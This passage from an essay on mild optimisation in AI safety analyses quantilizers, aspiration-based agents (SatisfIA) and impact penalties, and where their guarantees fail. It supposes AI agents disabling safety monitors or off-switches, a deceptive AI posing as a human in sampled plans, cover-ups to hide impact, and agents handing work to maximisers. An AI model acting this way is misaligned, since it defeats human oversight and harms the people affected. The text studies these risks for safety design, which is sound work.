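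Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also raises doubts about quantilizers. It describes them as a way to optimise less strongly, but predicts that they would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. This is a fair objection to using a quantilizer for everything. The theorem shows only that a quantilizer gets the most proxy utility possible under a given limit on density ratios, so it isn't useful to a developer who doesn't want that limit.

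### Targeted impact

Taylor also proposed a variant called targeted-impact quantilization. As MIRI describes it, the designers require the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. The hope was to get a larger share of the benefits of maximising than of its drawbacks.

Suppose a quantilizer writes reports containing vaccine designs. People want the reports to change the world a great deal through the vaccines, but not in other ways, such as by persuading the engineers who read them to give the AI more computing power. Say an ordinary human report has an intended effect of 10 and an unintended effect of 0.01. Limiting the total effect to at most 1 would rule out even the human reports. If the designers limit only the expected unintended effect to at most 1, they can use a quantilizer with q as low as 0.01, since it multiplies that effect by at most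 1/q, or 100, and 0.01 × 100 = 1.

Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement came from. The argument for targeted impact in Taylor's paper ends with the same condition as the argument for ordinary quantilizers, so it seems to produce the same algorithm. Plausibly, the algorithm is the same and the variant changes only what the designers count as a cost. The base distribution's actions can then have large effects on the world, as long as they have little effect of the wrong kind. This improves on limiting every kind of impact, but not on an ordinary quantilizer. The factor of 1/q also limits any benefit that can't be negative, so in expectation the vaccine designs can do at most 100 times as much good as the human ones.

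Narrowing the definition of cost to include only harm that arrives through unintended channels also has a drawback, because the bound no longer covers harm done by the design itself. Jermyn imagines a model that plays the part of a brilliant biologist and invents a very beneficial technology that also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

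## When does the guarantee fail or become too weak to help?

Under Taylor's bound, a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The bound did not cover the biologist's dangerous technology because the designers had chosen not to count that kind of harm. Even if they try to count every kind of harm, the bound depends on facts about the proxy and the base distribution that they may be unable to check. The bound can also hold but be too loose to be useful.

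### When the proxy leaves out benefits

The proof assumes that the proxy never underrates an action or, in Carey's extension, never underrates it by more than a fixed amount. But people do many useful things that nobody thinks to write into a goal. Traders who buy government bonds, for instance, may help keep public borrowing cheap. A quantilizer that stops buying bonds because they score poorly also loses this benefit.

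Carey analyses the difficulty as a "robust reward problem". An action's true value is U(a) + I(a), where U is the explicit reward the designers write down and I is the implicit reward they leave out, which is negative for hidden costs and positive for hidden benefits. The designers assume only that the average of I under the base distribution is at least −k, and they again judge each policy by the worst I an adversary could choose. The best policy depends on how large the hidden costs and benefits can be.

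| What the designers can assume | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Hidden benefits have a limit, but hidden costs may be any size | A quantilizer with a suitable q |
| Hidden costs have a limit, but hidden benefits may be any size | Either maximising or exact imitation |
| Both may be any size | Exact imitation |

The second row is surprising because a quantilizer looks like a sensible compromise between the other two policies. Suppose that no action of the trading program has a hidden cost above 100, and that the human traders' average implicit reward is at least −0.1. The traders earn 3.41 on average, so copying them guarantees a true value of at least 3.41 − 0.1 = 3.31. The maximiser earns 17 by flooding the market, so its guarantee is only 17 − 100 = −83.

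The 0.4-quantilizer, which did best in the previous section, never buys bonds. An adversary can give shares and market flooding a hidden cost of 100 each and give bonds a hidden benefit of 67. The traders' average hidden cost is still acceptable, because they buy bonds 60% of the time. The quantilizer incurs the full cost without the benefit, so its true value is 4.03 − 100, or about −96, which is worse than the maximiser's. If the largest possible hidden cost were 10, maximising would guarantee 7 and be the best of the three choices.

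When both costs and benefits can be any size, even a slight departure from imitation is risky. Suppose the program copies the traders but moves one percentage point of probability from bonds to shares. If bonds have a hidden benefit of 1 billion and shares a hidden cost of about 1.5 billion, the traders break even on average, while the program loses about 25 million on average.

Some tasks fit the first row, such as running a power station. A station that already runs well can't do much better than its operators expect, but it can go very wrong. An AI that acts freely in the world is harder to fit there, because its actions might do much unforeseen good as well as harm. MIRI reports a related result of Taylor's, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This could be true of everyday life, because leaving home a minute later changes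 whom a person meets, and the consequences may continue for centuries.

Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions eventually lead to a gain of a million and the other half to a loss of a million, so the person breaks even on average. If the designers count only the losses as hidden costs, k is 500,000, and the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 5 million. No action can lose more than a million, so the bound rules out nothing. The quantilizer may still do no harm on average. If the gains and losses are unrelated to the proxy, they will cancel out among the top-scoring tenth of actions too. The danger is that they may be related, particularly if the system can foresee consequences that people can't.

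People seem likely to notice when a familiar benefit disappears, switch the system off and add the benefit to the proxy, provided they can see the benefit and recover it. This doesn't restore the formal guarantee, but it makes the second and third rows less alarming for a system that works slowly under supervision.

### Where would a trusted distribution come from?

Demski and Garrabrant like that quantilizing lets designers trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, an apple picked at random is very likely to be fine. But they ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its expected error.

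Records of human behaviour can only partly show how rarely people cause disasters. Suppose a disaster has a hidden cost of 1 million, and the designers want disasters to add no more than 1 to the expected hidden cost. People must then cause a disaster in at most one in a million decisions. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/n. The designers would therefore need records of about 3 million decisions without a disaster. For a disaster with a hidden cost of 1 billion, they would need about 3 billion. They would also have to recognise the harm, which is difficult if it takes decades to appear. For the worst harms, the designers therefore need some reason besides a clean record to think people wouldn't cause them.

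Designers also need a usable copy of the human distribution. If they train a model to predict what people do, the quantilizer will sample from a distribution that includes the model's errors. Suppose a person would disable a safety monitor one time in a billion. A model trained on 10,000 decisions, none of which involved disabling the monitor, has too little data to show that the chance is so small. A simple rule for estimating the probability of something that hasn't happened yet would put it at about one in 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer can multiply that probability by up to ten, so it could disable the monitor one time in 1,000. That is a million times as often as the person would, and the model's error accounts for a factor of 100,000.

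In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a related result: a penalty for KL divergence from a base policy no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted agent would do. A quantilizer's limit on density ratios is stricter than a KL penalty, but it also depends on the quality of the distribution it refers to. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An agent following that principle would leave the monitor alone because, as far as it knows, the person might never touch it.

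A very accurate model causes a different problem. It might predict with near certainty that the person will buy bonds. Almost all of the top tenth of the distribution is then also bonds, and the quantilizer has little to choose between. One possible answer is to vary the circumstances slightly, by predicting what the person would do if the options came in another order or if some random word had just come to mind. This makes sense when people miss good options because they didn't think of them, but it can go wrong if the change affects which option is best. For example, predicting what a person would do in a slightly warmer room would add variety, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to wear a jacket.

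Instead of having the system imitate people, designers could give more probability to actions with a small measured impact on the world. Safety would then depend on the impact measure, which would have gaps like any other proxy.

Asking the model for more ability weakens the guarantee too. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines prompting a language model for the plan of a good and extremely capable person. The model may portray someone who only believes they are good. If the quantilizer draws many samples, some will come from stranger parts of the distribution, and one might come from a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant human biologist. A commenter replied that this filtering matters less than whether the training data was safe. The objections support each other, since a small share of bad data does the most damage when a system searches for rare, high-scoring outputs.

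Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds another agent. Whether it does also depends on the base distribution. If that distribution comes from software engineers, and one in five of them would hand the task to an optimising program, a 0.1-quantilizer could do so every time, because those actions could fill the top tenth from which it samples.

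### Choosing q without seeing the costs

Given a trusted distribution and a value for k, the designers can choose the expected hidden cost r they will accept and set q = k/r. If k is 0.1 and r is 1, q is 0.1. Demski and Garrabrant worry that lowering q from there will seem to improve performance while the risk rises unnoticed, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Armstrong described several ways the choice can go wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely actions. Of these, 9,000 are mediocre and score 1, 999 are good and score 10, and one is extreme and scores 20. Only the extreme action causes hidden harm, with a value of 1,000.

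| q | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.1 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 0.2 | 2.60 |
| 0.1 | 10.01 | 1 | 9.01 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 100 | −89 |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 1,000 | −980 |

At q = 0.5 the quantilizer includes too many mediocre actions. At q = 0.001 it keeps only ten actions, so the extreme one is a tenth of them. The best setting in the table is q = 0.1, but designers who could see only the proxy scores would be tempted to set q lower.

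In Armstrong's worst case, an action can score highly on the proxy only by doing harm. If every action's hidden harm is twice its proxy score, then its true value, the score minus the harm, is the negative of its score, and selecting for high scores always makes things worse. No value of q will help, because the designers have chosen a terrible proxy.

Discarding the very top of the distribution as well, and drawing only from actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles, helps if the harm is at the top. In the example it is, so the agent would choose among 900 good actions and never take the extreme one. If the designers don't know where the harm is, trimming the top makes the guarantee slightly worse. The same probability now falls on 9% of the distribution instead of 10%, so the density ratio rises from 10 to about 11. Trimming also can't raise the average score.

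Always taking the single action at the 99th percentile would be much worse. That action would be 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, just as if the agent had maximised. Designers who knew how the proxy's errors were distributed could calculate the best percentile and have the agent always take the action there. But small mistakes about the tail of the distribution, where designers have the least evidence, can change the calculated percentile a lot.

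Armstrong's own remedy was to set up the task so that an easy, safe option exists. The designers might ask for one paperclip, cap the utility there, and leave the AI some steel, simple machinery for melting and stretching it, and a pair of mechanical arms. People can see how to make a paperclip with these things, so they can be fairly confident that a safe plan exists, and there are probably many similar plans. The AI would choose at random among the plans that score within some percentage of the maximum.

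The cap is essential to this version. Without it, the agent in the example above would take the extreme action every time, because that action scores 20 and no other action comes within 10% of that. If the designers cap scores at 10, the 999 good actions tie with the extreme one, and the agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of choosing it. Choosing among near-best plans also avoids the endless inspections of the pink car, because the agent doesn't need the last fraction of a percent of certainty.

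This is a good way to use a quantilizer, but it relies on people being able to work out a solution themselves. Armstrong also suggested asking a counterfactual oracle how the proxy scores are spread out, which would help designers see how many good options there were. An oracle couldn't predict the hidden costs, since nobody can write them down.

### When small steps add up

So far the quantilizer has made only one choice. Most useful work takes many, and the simplest approach is to quantilize each of them separately. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. The trouble is that density ratios multiply. If each choice can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, a sequence of n choices can be up to

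(1/q)ⁿ

times as likely. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, that is a factor of ten billion. Something that people would do one time in ten billion could become a certainty, even though the agent stayed within its limit at every step.

Taylor illustrated this with a game of two rounds. In each round the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that much utility, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. If the agent quantilizes each round with q = 1/8, it always names numbers above 0.875 and earns an average total of 1.875. If it treats the two numbers as one action and draws from the best eighth of all pairs, the numbers only have to add up to at least 1.5, and it earns about 1.67 on average. If all the hidden cost lies in pairs where both numbers are above 0.875, quantilizing each round incurs 64 times the base distribution's expected cost, while quantilizing pairs incurs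 8 times.

Compounding matters only when the harm depends on how the steps combine. If each step does its own harm regardless of the others, the expected harm at each step, and therefore in total, is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. A 0.1-quantilizer's total expected harm would then be at most ten times the base distribution's, whether it takes ten steps or a thousand.

But the steps of a plan usually do combine. Buying 1% of a company's shares is harmless, but doing it 51 times gives the buyer control. Taylor gave a more extreme example, in which an AI buys or sells one share every minute and a person would be equally likely to do either. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. One possible record is the code of a dangerous AI. No single decision can be more than twice as likely as under the base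 distribution, but the complete record could be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Taylor didn't expect a quantilizer choosing minute by minute to write such a program. The example shows only that adding up the harm of separate steps isn't always safe.

### Quantilizing a whole policy

Designers can stop the compounding by quantilizing once, over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q however long the plan is.

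Quantilizing whole plans instead of individual steps preserves the guarantee but makes selection much weaker. Suppose a plan has 100 steps whose scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing every step with q = 0.1 raises the total score by about 175 on average, but lets the density ratio reach 10¹⁰⁰. Drawing from the best tenth of whole plans limits the ratio to 10, but raises the score by only about 17.5, a tenth as much.

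Searching through complete plans also looks impractical, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI safety, found a way to avoid this problem for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. In these processes, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. In Kosoy's version, each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. The designers assume that a trusted policy, such as a human's, has an average penalty of at most k.

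Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the trusted policy's share. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

average reward − k × (the largest value of Z(s) / Z₀(s) over all states)

The second part is the worst hidden cost that an adversary could arrange, as with the ordinary quantilizer. But the density ratio now compares how much time the agent and humans spend in each state, so it doesn't multiply with every step. If human traders spend 0.01% of their time in a position to control a market, an agent whose ratio never exceeds 10 can spend at most 0.1% of its time there, no matter how many small purchases lead up to it.

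Suppose k is 0.5. Copying the trusted policy gives an average reward of 6 and a ratio of 1, which guarantees 5.5. A second policy has an average reward of 10 but visits one state four times as often as the trusted policy does, which guarantees 8. A third has an average reward of 30 but visits one state 100 times as often, which guarantees −20. The agent chooses the second policy because its guarantee is the highest.

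*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find the best quantilal policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An earlier result had covered approximate solutions. The proof assumes that rewards lose value at a constant rate with delay. Planning with this safeguard is therefore not fundamentally harder than planning without it. The policy depends only on the current state, though it generally has to be partly random.

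The result assumes that harm depends only on which states the agent visits. In Taylor's share-trading example, the harm depends on the whole record of purchases and sales. The designers could make that record part of the state, but there would then be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ final states, and an algorithm polynomial in the number of states could not finish in practice. To keep the state smaller, they would have to know in advance which parts of the past mattered. Kosoy also assumes that the agent already knows how its actions change the state, which an AI in the real world would have to learn.

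### Results that people would almost never produce

Even with a safe base distribution and a single decision, the guarantee may be too weak for an ambitious task. Suppose people would produce some valuable result with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, counting every wording of every plan that would work. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 can multiply that probability by at most 1,000, so it would succeed at most about once in a billion attempts. To succeed reliably, it needs a q of about 2⁻⁴⁰, and the bound then allows about a trillion times the base distribution's expected hidden harm. If people would cause a certain disaster one time in a billion, the bound no longer rules out the quantilizer causing it every time.

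The designers can't solve this problem by choosing a better q, because the limit on how much a quantilizer can raise an outcome's probability, a factor of 1/q, is the same for good surprises and bad ones. The result depends on which are more common under the base distribution. If the disaster had a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁴⁰ would cause it at most about one time in a million. Someone who expects human-like plans to contain far more brilliant cures than subtle catastrophes could reasonably use a very small q. But nobody can measure either probability, because both are far too small to estimate from any record of what people have done.

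Repeating the process doesn't help either. Designers might train a new model on a quantilizer's outputs, use it as the next base distribution, and quantilize again. Each round would start from behaviour that seemed normal in the last one. But with q = 0.1, six rounds can multiply the original hidden harm by a million, just as six separate steps can.

One critic concluded from this kind of reasoning that quantilizers are a failure, arguing that a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. That limit is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 40 bits for q = 2⁻⁴⁰.

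The proof shows that a quantilizer and a maximiser with limited output can each roughly match the other. It assumes that a strategy which takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ under the base distribution. The best n-bit strategy then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so a quantilizer with q of about 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well. Conversely, if a fixed procedure draws a long list of strategies at random from the base distribution, about one in 2ⁿ will belong to the quantilizer's top fraction, so one will probably appear within the first few times 2ⁿ entries. Its position in the list takes only slightly more than n bits to write down, so a maximiser with that much output can name it. Safety researchers had already judged that limiting an AI's output wasn't enough, so the critic saw no reason to expect more from a quantilizer.

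The calculation is useful, but the conclusion doesn't account for the base distribution. The proof uses one in which any short program is fairly likely, including dangerous ones. A quantilizer based on human behaviour instead uses its bits to choose among things that people might do. Forty bits could be enough to write a harmful instruction if the output were unconstrained, but here they can only pick the highest-scoring of a trillion human plans.

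If a quantilizer controls a coffee-making robot by choosing among random motor commands, it would need an extremely small q to make any coffee, because almost all such commands would just make the robot twitch. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer that keeps the best quarter of their attempts should do better than they do, with only two bits of selection. It would also be about as safe as they are, since it could make any accident at most four times as likely as it is when they steer.

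The reply preserves the quantilizer's safety but little of its power. Two bits of selection are enough to make coffee because people nearly know how to do it already. Tasks further beyond human ability need more selection, which weakens the safety gained from using human behaviour as the base distribution.

Designers could let the system select more strongly if they accepted a weaker guarantee. Taylor's bound covers every possible hidden cost, including absurd ones that apply only to a particular arrangement of words. Designers could instead protect only against costs that a second AI could learn to recognise. The second AI could, for example, bet on whether each action came from a person or from the system, and the system would lose reward whenever the difference was easy to tell. The system could then take actions that no person would have been likely to choose, as long as the second AI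 couldn't recognise anything odd about them. This might work well in practice, but there would again be no limit on harm that the second AI couldn't recognise.

### When someone can check the result

In some fields, people can let a system produce very unlikely outputs because they have another way to tell good ones from bad. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The two communities certified it as correct the next day.

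Claude isn't a quantilizer. A quantilizer that could be at most modestly more likely than a human to take any given action would have had almost no chance of finding the proof, since mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years without success. But the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how likely a human was to write it. The proxy, passing the checker, is almost the same as the goal, a correct proof, so a harder search has very little to exploit apart from mistakes in the checker or in the statement of the theorem.

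Checking each step can also greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a solution takes 40 consecutive steps, and a person has an even chance of choosing each one correctly. A system that can check only the finished solution needs about a trillion attempts. If it can check each step before moving on, it needs about two attempts per step, or 80 in all. Real proofs are harder to search this way, because a step can be valid and still lead nowhere. The density ratio of the complete solution is still about a trillion, so Taylor's bound gives no stronger guarantee than before, and the designers are relying on the checker instead.

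A proof checker verifies only the proof. It can't detect harm that the system does while searching, such as taking over other people's computers to run the search. Nor can it tell whether 17 million lines of text also contain something meant to influence a reader. The operators could address the risk of influence by letting only the checker read the text and keeping a single bit, that the theorem is true. They would then have a very low-bandwidth oracle, but would lose whatever mathematicians might learn from the proof.

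Few other tasks have such a complete test. A clinical trial can show that a drug shrinks tumours within two years, but not how it will affect patients after twenty years. The only way to test a plan to reform an economy may be to carry it out. In those cases, a quantilizer with a moderate q can offer a meaningful guarantee about plans close to what people already do, but making q tiny enough to get unusual plans leaves hardly any guarantee.

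## Can an agent aim for a target range and use the slack for safety?

A quantilizer chooses at random among its better actions. SatisfIA, a project that grew out of work begun in 2023, instead gives an agent a target range and explicit safety rules for choosing among the many ways to reach it. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads the mostly volunteer team. One of the project's examples is a powerful AI that manages the climate. It would keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than maximise a function of temperature and GDP.

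The project calls such a target an aspiration. A satisficer's threshold is only a minimum, but an aspiration usually has a maximum too, as in Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer.

### Passing the target along

The agent needs a model that predicts the results of its actions. It works backwards from the end of the task to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each state and after each action. Any target between the two is achievable. If the target lies 30% of the way up the range, a very crude method is to maximise throughout with a probability of 30% and otherwise minimise throughout. SatisfIA points out that an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate this way might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

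The project's algorithm adjusts the target after every step instead. Suppose a household robot must bring home an average of 2.5 to 3 apples per trip. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that gets there before closing time on two trips out of three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

| First action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
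| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the robot takes the bus. Its target of 2.5 to 3 runs from a quarter of the way up the bus's range to halfway up. If the robot reaches the market in time, the available range is 3 to 6, and the same positions in that range give a new target of 3.75 to 4.5. If it arrives too late, the only possible total is 0, so that becomes its new target. The average over both cases is between 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 and 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, as the original target requires.

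To finish the task, the robot can buy two packs with any probability between a quarter and a half, and one pack otherwise. If that probability is one third, the robot averages 4 apples when it reaches the market and about 2.7 per trip overall.

In general, if a target lies a fraction λ of the way up an action's range, the target for the next state s′ is

lowest(s′) + λ × (highest(s′) − lowest(s′))

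This meets the original target in expectation as long as the probabilities in the agent's model are correct. On any single trip, however, the robot may return with no apples or with six.

Sometimes an action can't meet the target alone, and the agent has to mix it with another. If the target is exactly 2.5 and the robot considers only walking and staying at home, it can walk five times in six and buy one pack each time. Once it sets off, it must buy as few apples as possible, so it behaves like a minimiser for the rest of the trip. In the opposite situation, an agent that has fallen short would maximise from then on. Designers can avoid some of this by calculating the ranges from two moderate policies instead of the two most extreme ones.

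### Several measures at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The target is then a region in a space whose dimensions are apples, oranges and money, and the agent never combines the three into a single score.

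The set of totals the agent could reach may have a very complicated shape, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside it. With d measures, it picks d + 1 reference policies and treats their expected totals as the corners of a simplex (a triangle for two measures, a tetrahedron for three). The agent can reach any point inside the simplex by mixing the reference policies.

Suppose the measures are apples bought and euros spent, and the reference policies are to buy nothing, to buy 12 apples from a cheap stall for €6, and to buy 12 from an expensive shop for €18. Mixing them with probabilities of 1/6, 7/12 and 1/4 gives an average of 10 apples for an average of €8.

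The simplex tells the agent which targets are still reachable, but the agent does not have to follow the reference policies. At each step it:

1. picks one action freely, by any rule the designers like;
2. picks another action towards each corner of the simplex, to correct for the free choice if necessary;
3. moves a copy of the target region into each of these actions' own simplexes, shrinking it if it doesn't fit;
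4. finds probabilities that keep the average of the copies inside the original target, while making the free choice as likely as possible;
5. draws an action, observes the result and adjusts the target for the new state.

Dima and colleagues prove that this meets the target in expectation if the target overlaps the starting simplex. They also prove that suitable reference policies exist for every reachable target. The proofs assume a finite task in which the agent knows the probabilities and never returns to an earlier state.

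The calculation takes fairly little compute. Preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Each later decision takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. If the target region is itself a simplex, the bound on the work per decision grows with the fourth power of the number of measures, so doubling that number could multiply the work by 16.

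Finding good reference policies is the only part without a proven limit. In 1,000 random environments for each number of measures d from one to eight, the search averaged fewer than 2d + 1 attempts, or fewer than 17 for eight measures. But as with Kosoy's quantilal policies, this efficiency is of little use when the number of states is astronomical.

### Using the slack

A maximiser usually has only one best policy, so choosing a safer one would lower its score. An agent with a target has many acceptable policies. The robot could meet its target of 2.5 to 3 apples by taking the bus, or by walking to the market and buying one pack, which gives exactly 3 apples every time. If it were designed to choose the acceptable policy with the most predictable result, it would walk.

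The choice matters because the guarantee covers only the measured totals. The trading program from earlier could meet a target by occasionally flooding the market or by buying shares. A rule that counted disruption to markets would steer it towards buying shares.

Random choice protects people only if few of the plans that meet the target are harmful. Suppose 30% of them are. An agent that picks one uniformly at random does harm 30% of the time. If a safety rule screens out nine in ten of the harmful plans and none of the others, the figure falls to about 4%, but if the rule overlooks this kind of harm, the figure stays at 30%. An aspiration-based agent's target doesn't limit how unusual its actions may be, so unlike a quantilizer, the agent has no bound on harm that its designers overlooked.

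A good safety rule is hard to design. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Under a rule to keep its remaining target away from the extremes of what is still possible, the agent harvests six apples on each of the first two days. Under a rule to avoid extreme daily amounts, it does nothing for four days and then has to harvest two, six and six. When the designers add the two rules together, the agent still harvests six on the first day.

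These rules fail because they look only one step ahead. Dima and colleagues suggest some that look further, including one they call disordering potential. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned:

H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a))

The sum is over the available actions a, and H(s, a) is the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause after taking a. If the agent's actions have deterministic results and it could bring about four different futures, its potential is 2 bits. With about 1,000 possible futures, it is 10 bits. An agent that avoids high potential would tend to stay out of positions from which it could do many things, which is loosely related to avoiding power.

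Even then, Dima and colleagues advise against always choosing the action with the best safety score, because any list of safety rules may leave something out. Their agent draws actions at random, with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the combined safety score and β sets how strongly the agent favours lower losses. If β is 1 and two actions have losses of 1 and 3, the agent takes the safer one about 88% of the time.

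### Limiting side effects

Researchers had worked on side effects before SatisfIA, mostly as penalties for maximisers. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein proposed a "low impact" AI that maximises

u − μR

Here u is the task goal, R is a penalty that measures how much the world differs from one in which nobody had switched the AI on, and μ sets the weight of that penalty. The designers could calculate R by comparing predictions for billions of facts about the two worlds, from the weather to share prices. They would start with μ so high that the AI did nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI became useful.

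Armstrong and Levinstein found a partial solution to the problem that a low-impact AI seems unable to do anything important. Suppose only a laser can stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical, and each assumes the other is switched off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss regardless of its answer, so an accurate answer seems to have little impact. People then combine the two answers and hit the asteroid.

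Attainable utility preservation measures impact by changes in what the agent is able to do. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents the method, which dates from work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020. The designers give the agent its task and a set of other, auxiliary goals. At each step it receives the task reward minus a penalty:

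R(s, a) − (λ / scale) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is how well it could do after doing nothing for one step. The scale can be the sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing) over the auxiliary goals.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. The quickest route through a room earns a task reward of 1 but permanently pushes a crate into a corner, which lowers two of the values to 4. The penalty is λ × 12/30, or 0.4λ. A longer route earns 0.9 and changes each value by 0.5, for a penalty of 0.05λ. With λ at 1, the longer route scores 0.85 after the penalty and the quickest scores 0.6, so the robot takes the longer route. With λ at 0.1, the scores are 0.895 and 0.96, so it takes the quickest route and pushes the crate.

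The formula penalises gains in the agent's ability as well as losses, in a direct attempt to discourage power-seeking. For example, disabling an off-switch counts as a large impact because it would help the agent with almost any goal, even though it damages nothing that matters to the task.

In small gridworlds, agents trained with the penalty avoided trapping a crate and left their off-switch working, while ordinary agents did neither. The auxiliary goals could be random, so the designers didn't have to know which things in the room people valued. Turner and colleagues later obtained similar results in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, with no loss of performance on the task. These were simple simulations, and Turner does not claim that the method reliably stops AI agents from seeking power.

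### A target for impact

An agent that tries to drive its impact to zero is an extreme optimiser. It might erase every trace of its work, or stop people from reacting to it because their reactions count as impact. In Yudkowsky's example, a cancer patient has to die so that the statistics don't change. Attainable utility preservation is less exposed to this problem, since the agent can always avoid the penalty by doing nothing for a step. But the agent might build a helper that gathers power while the agent's own abilities stay the same.

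SatisfIA's framework suggests replying that impact can be treated as one more measure with an acceptable range. Suppose a careful plan has an expected impact of 0.6, and adding an elaborate cover-up would reduce this to 0.0001. An agent that minimises impact chooses the cover-up. If any expected impact up to 1 is acceptable, both plans qualify, and the agent has no need for the cover-up.

A limit on average impact still allows dangerous gambles. A plan with a one-in-1,000 chance of an impact of 900 has an average impact of only 0.9. Designers using Dima and colleagues' algorithm can address this by setting targets for the probabilities of events, such as at least a 90% chance of finishing the task and at most a one-in-a-million chance of an impact above 10. The agent's model would have to estimate the probabilities of very rare events accurately, and the definition of impact could still leave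 out something that matters.

### Is maximising the real problem?

The same approach can prevent the endless checking that affects an agent with a capped goal. In the discussion under *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig explains that an acceptable task would include a desired probability of success well below 100%. If the task is to get a pink car with a probability between 95% and 99%, the agent has no reason to inspect the paint forever. An odd side effect of the upper limit is that, if painting the car works 99.9% of the time, the agent has to skip the job on nearly one occasion in a hundred to stay within its range.

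Some readers thought Heitzig was attacking the wrong problem. One argued that any highly competent agent whose goals differ from people's is dangerous, whether or not it maximises, and that power is useful for limited goals too. Heitzig replied that people might survive an agent that turned 10% of the world into paperclips, but not one that used all of it. He agreed that power could help with limited goals but had seen no formal argument that non-maximisers would be just as likely to seek power. That question remains in dispute. He regards giving up maximisation as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

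Another reader doubted that a non-maximising agent was coherent, since a utility function can describe any consistent agent. Heitzig answered that such a function may contain no information about how the agent decides. For any program, one can define a function that equals 1 for whatever the program outputs and 0 for everything else. The program "maximises" that function without ever searching for a maximum.

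This answer works for the agent's own decisions, but an aspiration-based agent might still meet its target by building or hiring a maximiser, as a satisficer might. The SatisfIA project acknowledges that a rule against causing others to maximise is outside its current scope.

The project also assumes that designers write the decision rule themselves and keep it separate from the model of the world. That excludes agents that are a single trained neural network, so the guarantees don't carry over directly to today's language models.

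### From learning to planning

The first experiments trained agents to learn the behaviour by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the experiments as the work of a bachelor's student supervised by Heitzig, and *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* reports the results. The agents did well when they only had to choose repeatedly between slot machines with different average payouts, but they struggled in more complex settings.

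Hitting a target requires more accurate estimates than maximising does. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 6, but a half-trained agent estimates them at 5 and 3. A maximiser still chooses correctly because the estimates are in the right order. An agent with a target of 8 estimates that even the better action falls short, so it takes that action every time and overshoots. The trained agents made this kind of mistake, collecting too much reward early in each round and learning to avoid reward later.

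Subtracting each reward from the target and aiming for the remainder was simpler and more stable than rescaling the target. However, the remainder can be impossible to reach. For example, an agent with a target of 10 might unexpectedly receive 15 and have no way to lose any. Rescaling matched the simpler method in two of the environments after a million training steps, once the estimates had become accurate, but still performed poorly in an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit.

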